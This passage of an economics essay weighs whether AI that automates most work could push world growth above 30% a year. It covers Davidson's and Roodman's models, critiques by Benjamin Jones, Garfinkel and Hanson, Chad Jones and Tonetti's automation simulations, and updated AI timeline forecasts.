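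Growth passes 30% after seven doublings and about 76 years. It stays at or below 4.2% for more than half of that time, so for about 40 years this path would be hard to distinguish from an optimistic version of the standard story. The date depends heavily on the starting rate. An economy that begins at 2.5% takes eight doublings and about 93 years.

When Davidson used random draws instead of the average, his median date for explosive growth was 2082 if all the data counted equally, about 40 years later than in Roodman's model. The 80% range ran from 2035 to 2870. Giving less weight to old data moved the median to 2093, with a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it would never happen. In that version, evidence from 1820 counted about half as much as evidence from 2000, and evidence from 3000 BCE about a quarter as much.

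Davidson suspected that his model was too cautious, since growth might partly return to its old trend, and that the truth lay somewhere between the two models. But neither model allows for the demographic transition. He suggested that someone who thought AI would take another three decades to affect growth should delay the median by about 30 years, to around 2110. The dates seem to show that the forecast still holds from a more sensible starting point, but with far less precision than Roodman's range of 2034 to 2065 implies.

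### A smooth climb or a few steps

All of this assumes that growth rose gradually over thousands of years. Growth must once have been far slower than today, because if incomes had always grown at modern rates, people a few centuries before 1870 would have been too poor to survive. But the data from before about 1500 are too unreliable to show clearly how it rose. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled many of the population estimates, half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally made up numbers.

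Kremer argued that random errors in the population estimates would tend to hide acceleration. If historians underestimate the population in one century, the growth that follows looks too fast, so a small population seems to go with rapid growth. Even so, the growth rates in his data don't rise steadily. World population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE and then more slowly for the next 1,200 years, although there were at least three times as many people as in 1000 BCE.

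Davidson tested how much the forecasts depend on old data by removing them. The table gives each model's median year for explosive growth.

| Data start in | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Both medians stay before 2100 without the data from before 1300, but not without the data from before 1600. (The later dates in the middle column are rough, since Roodman's model fits the shorter series badly.)

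Davidson also fitted the model using only data from before 1600, which leaves out the industrial revolution and everything after it. *B* fell from 0.55 to 0.18, which means the growth rate would rise by just 13% with each doubling of output, and the median date for explosive growth would be 2951. But *B* went back up to 0.50 when he started this series in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE, a change that removes a single data point. The data from before 1600 therefore can't settle whether growth accelerated slowly or almost as fast as in the full record, because the result depends on a guess about the size of the Stone Age economy.

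Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed drafts of the report, did a longer analysis and found very little evidence of smooth acceleration before the industrial era. He proposed that growth was slow and roughly constant until about 1500, then rose in one gradual step until about 1900. Most research on very long-run growth likewise emphasizes a single transformation around the industrial revolution. Roodman's results give this view some support. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded the 90th percentile of his model's predictions from earlier data, and three such misses in a row suggest that something had changed.

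The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2000 that growth had sped up in steps, with hunting, farming and industry each having a steady growth rate much higher than the one before. The very distant past fits this account better than it fits a smooth curve. When Roodman fitted his model to data going back a million years, it gave a 98% chance that civilization would eventually collapse. Davidson answers that ideas couldn't spread widely until people had language, and that people couldn't accumulate much capital until they settled down. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that the way growth works has changed at least once.

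Even if economic growth has risen in steps rather than smoothly, it could still become explosive. Hanson calculated that if the next step resembled the earlier ones, it could come within a century and leave the economy doubling every two weeks or less. Even doubling every two years would mean growth of 41% a year. Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation, discusses this in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog, Cold Takes. He calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess but admits there is no strong reason for the steps to follow a pattern. He thinks his own conclusions would stay about the same if past growth had not accelerated smoothly, though the arguments for them would be weaker.

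Two or three past steps with different causes would be a considerably weaker basis for a forecast than the feedback between people and ideas. The feedback identifies what would have to change for growth to speed up again, while the steps show only that growth can jump and give almost no idea of when it will. Someone who accepts the steps as the whole explanation holds the ignorance story. Davidson thinks the feedback was probably important but agrees that it isn't the whole explanation, which seems about as much as the data can support.

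### Ten times or three points

If growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3% and from 0.3% to 3%, a further rise to 30% can look like a continuation of the pattern. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review he wrote at Open Philanthropy's request, objects that these ratios are misleading. Growth started close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any ratio. If ancient growth was 0.03%, it has since risen a hundredfold, and by the same logic a further hundredfold rise to 300% would have a precedent. Measured in percentage points, the increase is about 3 whichever ancient figure one picks, and growth has never risen by anything like 30 points.

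Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and that he should rely on it less. But he imagined two economists in 1600 having the same argument. One points out that growth has already risen tenfold and could do so again. The other replies that it has only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points, and wrongly dismisses 3% growth as absurd because the economy would have to double every 25 years. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, so that nobody could justify any forecast by choosing a low enough ancient rate.

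Davidson's example is a reason not to dismiss 30% growth just because it sounds crazy, which is all he claimed for it. But he chose 1600 knowing what came next. An economist in the early 1900s who predicted another tenfold rise would have been wrong for the next century.

Davidson acknowledges that the choice between ratios and differences also matters for the growth multiplier model. Growth has risen by about 3 percentage points over about fifteen doublings of world output, or 0.2 points per doubling. If it kept rising by 0.2 points per doubling instead of by 40%, it would take about 135 more doublings and over 800 years to get from 3% to 30%. The economy would by then be about 10^40 times its present size, so in practice growth would never reach 30%. The growth record alone doesn't establish which rule is right. The reason to multiply is the theory that a larger economy supports more research,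 so the strength of the tenfold argument depends on the strength of that theory.

Besides arguing that bottlenecks would hold AI back, Benjamin Jones objected to the scale of the change. He estimated that 25 years of 30% growth in income per person would make people about 1,000 times richer (the exact figure is closer to 700), while average US income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Davidson replied that this comparison understates past progress, because most ancient progress supported more people instead of raising incomes. He preferred to say that ten years at 30% would bring roughly as much technological progress as the past hundred years. Benjamin Jones accepted the point about population. He still found sustained 30% growth very extreme, since a century of it would multiply incomes 250 billion times, but he thought a burst of about a decade was more plausible.

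## What advanced AI would change, and what could hold growth back

AI that could do people's jobs would restart the old feedback loop, because a richer economy can always build more machines. Davidson gives a deliberately extreme example in which Google announces robots that can do anything a human worker can for less money. Total labor would be the number of people plus the number of robots. The world could spend some of its output on more robots, and the larger workforce would produce more output and more ideas, as extra people once did.

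### Machines in place of people

The argument doesn't depend on Kremer's account of ancient history. Davidson got the same result from the semi-endogenous model of modern growth by giving capital a role in research as well as production. He adapted this version from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones. Capital's exponent is α in production and β in research.

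When technology *A* improves, output rises and people invest part of the increase in more capital. Once capital has caught up, it is proportional to *A*^(1/(1−α)), so its contribution to research is proportional to *A*^(β/(1−α)). But the next 1% improvement now takes more research, in proportion to *A*^(1−φ). Growth accelerates if

β/(1−α) > 1−φ.

This is Kremer's condition with machines in place of people. The table shows what happens when technology doubles, using the estimate of φ by Bloom's team. Davidson rounds that estimate to −2, so the right side of the condition is 3.

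| Capital's exponent in production and research | β/(1−α) | Research effort from extra capital | Research effort the next 1% gain takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.6 times as much | 8 times as much |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 times as much | 8 times as much |
| 0.9 | 9 | 512 times as much | 8 times as much |

Capital's exponent today is 0.4, matching capital's share of income, and at that level machines alone can't make growth accelerate. If machines took over everyone's work, the exponent might rise to about 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 for land and natural resources. The condition for accelerating growth would then hold easily, even with ideas getting harder to find as fast as Bloom's team estimated.

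Capital's share of income, one of the signs that Nordhaus checked, should therefore give some warning of explosive growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) puts it at 35% for American private business in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. If it kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 75% shortly after 2100. Davidson thought 75% was unlikely within two decades but possible by the end of the century.

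Capital, such as machines and buildings, could not catch up as fast as the bottom row of the table suggests, because it has to be built. Chad Jones and Tonetti assume that an economy invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If its capital is worth two and a half years of output, it grows by 3% a year. It could keep growing by 30% a year at the same investment rate only if its capital were worth no more than about seven months of output. If it invested half its output, the limit would be about 17 months. So even robots that can do every job would not bring explosive growth if they were slow and expensive to make.

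### What if half the work were free?

The 2017 paper by Aghion and his coauthors also contains the main objection to explosive growth, the argument about weak links that Chad Jones still makes. In Davidson's example, machines make the bread and cheese for sandwiches almost instantly, but a person still has to put them together, so sandwiches get made only as fast as that person works.

The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all spending, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

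(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table applies this formula to half of all tasks, weighted by spending. Its last column gives the share of tasks that AI would have to do infinitely well to produce ten years of 30% growth, which multiplies output nearly fourteenfold.

| σ | Output if half of all tasks are free | Years of 30% growth this equals | Share of tasks needed for ten years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
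| 2/3 | 4 times | 5.3 | 73% |
| 1/2 | 2 times | 2.6 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.1 | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 0.7 | 99.997% |

Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed about this calculation. Jones said that with the usual value for σ, infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income per person by only 50%. Davidson understood the standard value to be 2/3, which gives a fourfold increase, whereas a 50% gain would need a σ of about 0.37. Even a fourfold increase would amount to only about five years of explosive growth, and only if the automation happened that quickly. Spread over 20 years, it would be about 7% a year.

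More recent work by Chad Jones assumes lower values of σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation from Jones's latest essay in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, worth half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. That matches a σ of 0.2.

The formula somewhat understates the gains, because it assumes that the workers and machines AI replaces do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, each gain in the second column would double. The value of σ is also very uncertain. Economists can only estimate it from an economy in which no large part of the work has ever been free, and people might reorganize a great deal to take advantage of free labor. Still, if σ is anywhere near 0.3, the explosive growth story requires AI that can do practically all tasks, not just most.

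### Traffic, doctors and particle colliders

Benjamin Jones doubted that even full automation would be enough for explosive growth, because many activities don't improve when more machines do them. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. Travel would improve only if someone invented a much faster vehicle, and invention has its own bottlenecks. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, the result would take years.

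He also wrote in 2021 that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work. That claim has dated. In May 2026, Chad Jones showed an audience at Stanford that a model from the AI company Anthropic did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. The earlier points about traffic and experiments don't depend on how clever the AI is.

Davidson replied that a lot of growth could come from things that need little new infrastructure. Expert AI systems could give everyone as much medical advice, teaching and therapy as they wanted, and guide factory workers and plumbers through their jobs. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world income is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to $1 million within 18 years would mean growth of roughly 30% a year.

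Benjamin Jones answered that this was a different argument, about poor countries catching up. They lag mainly because of weak property rights, corruption and conflict, and he saw no account of how AI would solve these problems. Davidson thought a shortage of skills explained part of the gap, since skilled people who move to poor countries still earn high salaries. That may be true, but a million dollars' worth of consumption also includes large houses and private travel, which expert advice can't supply.

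They also disagreed about timing. Davidson expected the output of AI services to grow greatly before their falling price made them a minor part of total output. Benjamin Jones saw no reason for a delay, since the price has to fall for people to buy the extra services. Davidson then conceded that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth, but suggested that AI could switch to producing whatever people valued next, such as treatments that let them live for a thousand years.

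Adjustment costs could also slow growth. Going from horses to airplanes required airports, supply chains and new skills, and left little work for stables and coach drivers. Growth of 30% a year would require changes on that scale every few years. Benjamin Jones expected the people who lose out to resist. Pilots, doctors, lawyers and unionized government workers would have reasons to block AI that could replace them, and governments already struggle with the job losses that come with ordinary growth.

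Davidson agreed that resistance could delay explosive growth significantly but doubted that it could prevent such growth permanently. If one region let AI and robots run its economy, others would copy it or fall behind. A region with 1% of world output that grew by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, would match the rest combined in about 20 years. However, the region would need chips, energy and raw materials from countries that might not want to sell them, and a delay of a few decades could be enough to push explosive growth past 2100.

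### A forecast from past automation

Chad Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast firms have automated tasks. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms automate it when machines become cheaper. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several parts of the American economy and judge how far each was automated at different dates. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

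Combining these shares with official data, they estimated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. If automation was half as fast, the minimum gap between machines' and people's annual improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

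They then simulated the future, with AI automating research as well as production and σ set at 0.3. In the slow case, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business. Income per person is growing by only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

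That was the March 2026 version. In Chad Jones's May slides, growth in the fast case rises to 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which discusses a later version of the paper, dates this to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2.

The two cases turn out differently because they have different values of a number that Chad Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which works much like *r* in the toy economy of workshops. Growth can settle at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Φ is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies that growth will eventually reach 19% a year, though extremely slowly. A Φ of 0.90 would imply 9%. Because the slow case is so close to the border, small errors in measuring past automation have large effects on the forecast for the very long run.

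In this work's fast case, growth passes 30% a year well before 2100, which places that case in the explosive growth story. Economists often cite the work as a reason to expect modest growth, but it supports that only for the next few decades. The fast case's dates are probably too early, because the simulation begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. The fast case is better read as a prediction that explosive growth would begin roughly 40 years after machines throughout the economy started improving as fast as computers.

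The outcome also depends on whether the last few tasks are automated. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth ends up at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Chad Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. They suggest that people may still do some tasks for decades, such as comforting a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. In the slow case, it takes about 75 years before anyone could tell from the growth figures whether such tasks will eventually be automated.

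### Could the last tasks go quickly?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that economists and AI optimists disagree mostly because they differ in how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links matter but expects people to stop being the weak links. Bayesian Investor considers data on past automation a poor guide because AI has become general. Earlier machines each took over a few tasks, while a robot that can learn any job would take over all the remaining tasks at once. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040, with energy and other physical limits as the new bottlenecks.

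This is the right part of the model to question, since its slow case assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated one after another, as they were in the past. The 2030 date is much less convincing, because it largely assumes that rapid progress in software and other cognitive work will extend to physical work. Even a robot that could do every job in 2030 would have to be manufactured in enormous numbers.

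Growth could also accelerate even if AI never automates every task. Davidson gives the example of automating half of all tasks in one year, then two thirds of those left, then three quarters of the rest. Some tasks always remain, but they become unimportant fast enough for growth to keep rising, as long as technology also improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can also explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), firms automate using data they gather as they produce. They automate the last tasks slowly, yet growth still becomes explosive, while wages stagnate.

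People might keep doing some tasks because customers want a human carer, priest or athlete. Davidson doubts this would prevent explosive growth. For these jobs to hold back the whole economy, almost all spending would have to go to them, and governments would have to spend almost nothing on weapons or control of resources. Until that happened, the rest of the economy could grow very fast.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined a wider set of nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. They judged most of these unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but thought high confidence was unwarranted. They were most uncertain about how strongly governments would regulate AI, how much physical inputs would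 limit production, and how quickly automation could happen.

Physical inputs are hard to assess because there is little evidence about economies growing this fast. Davidson points out that China grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and that bacteria can double every ten minutes. But China was adopting technology that already existed, and bacteria double that fast only while they have plenty of food. An economy growing at 30% a year would have to expand its mines, power stations and chip factories at about the same pace, or find ways to need much less from them. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half, though he admits he spent very little time on the question.

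### How likely is it?

In the main text of his report, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than one third that it would then cause explosive growth. His best estimate, given in an appendix, was about 30%, based on roughly a 45% chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2080 and a 60% chance that it would then cause explosive growth. He gave 25% to steady growth and about 40% to a slowdown, making a slowdown the most likely outcome.

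The 45% was a compromise between widely differing estimates. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 put the chance of full automation by 2080 at about 30% or 60%, depending on the question's wording. Cotra put the chance of human-level AI by then at about 70%, and Davidson's own earlier estimate, based on historical analogies, was 15%.

Forecasts made in 2026 are higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it did arrive, the median expert expected it by 2050 and gave a 75% chance of it by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives about a 60% chance by 2065, fifteen years before Davidson's date.

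Every forecaster tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) who revised an AGI forecast between January and April 2026 moved it to an earlier date.

Replacing Davidson's 45% with the panel's 60% would raise his estimate of explosive growth from 27% to 36%, but the 45% and 60% are based on different definitions of AI. The panel's definition leaves out physical work and includes AI that costs up to five times as much as the people it could replace, which few employers would buy. Davidson had in mind AI that greatly speeds up automation across production, research and the adoption of new technology. The new forecasts are good evidence that the automation of cognitive work will come sooner than he assumed, but much weaker evidence about robots.

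The 60% chance that sufficient AI would lead to explosive growth is harder to update, because no survey or experiment tests it directly. Davidson has continued to work on this question, including in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, which he wrote in 2025 with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Chad Jones and Tonetti list that paper among the works that highlight the possibility of explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti also ran two simulations of their own, which differ mainly in how fast machines improve. One gives growth of under 3% in 2075, and the other gives far above 30%.
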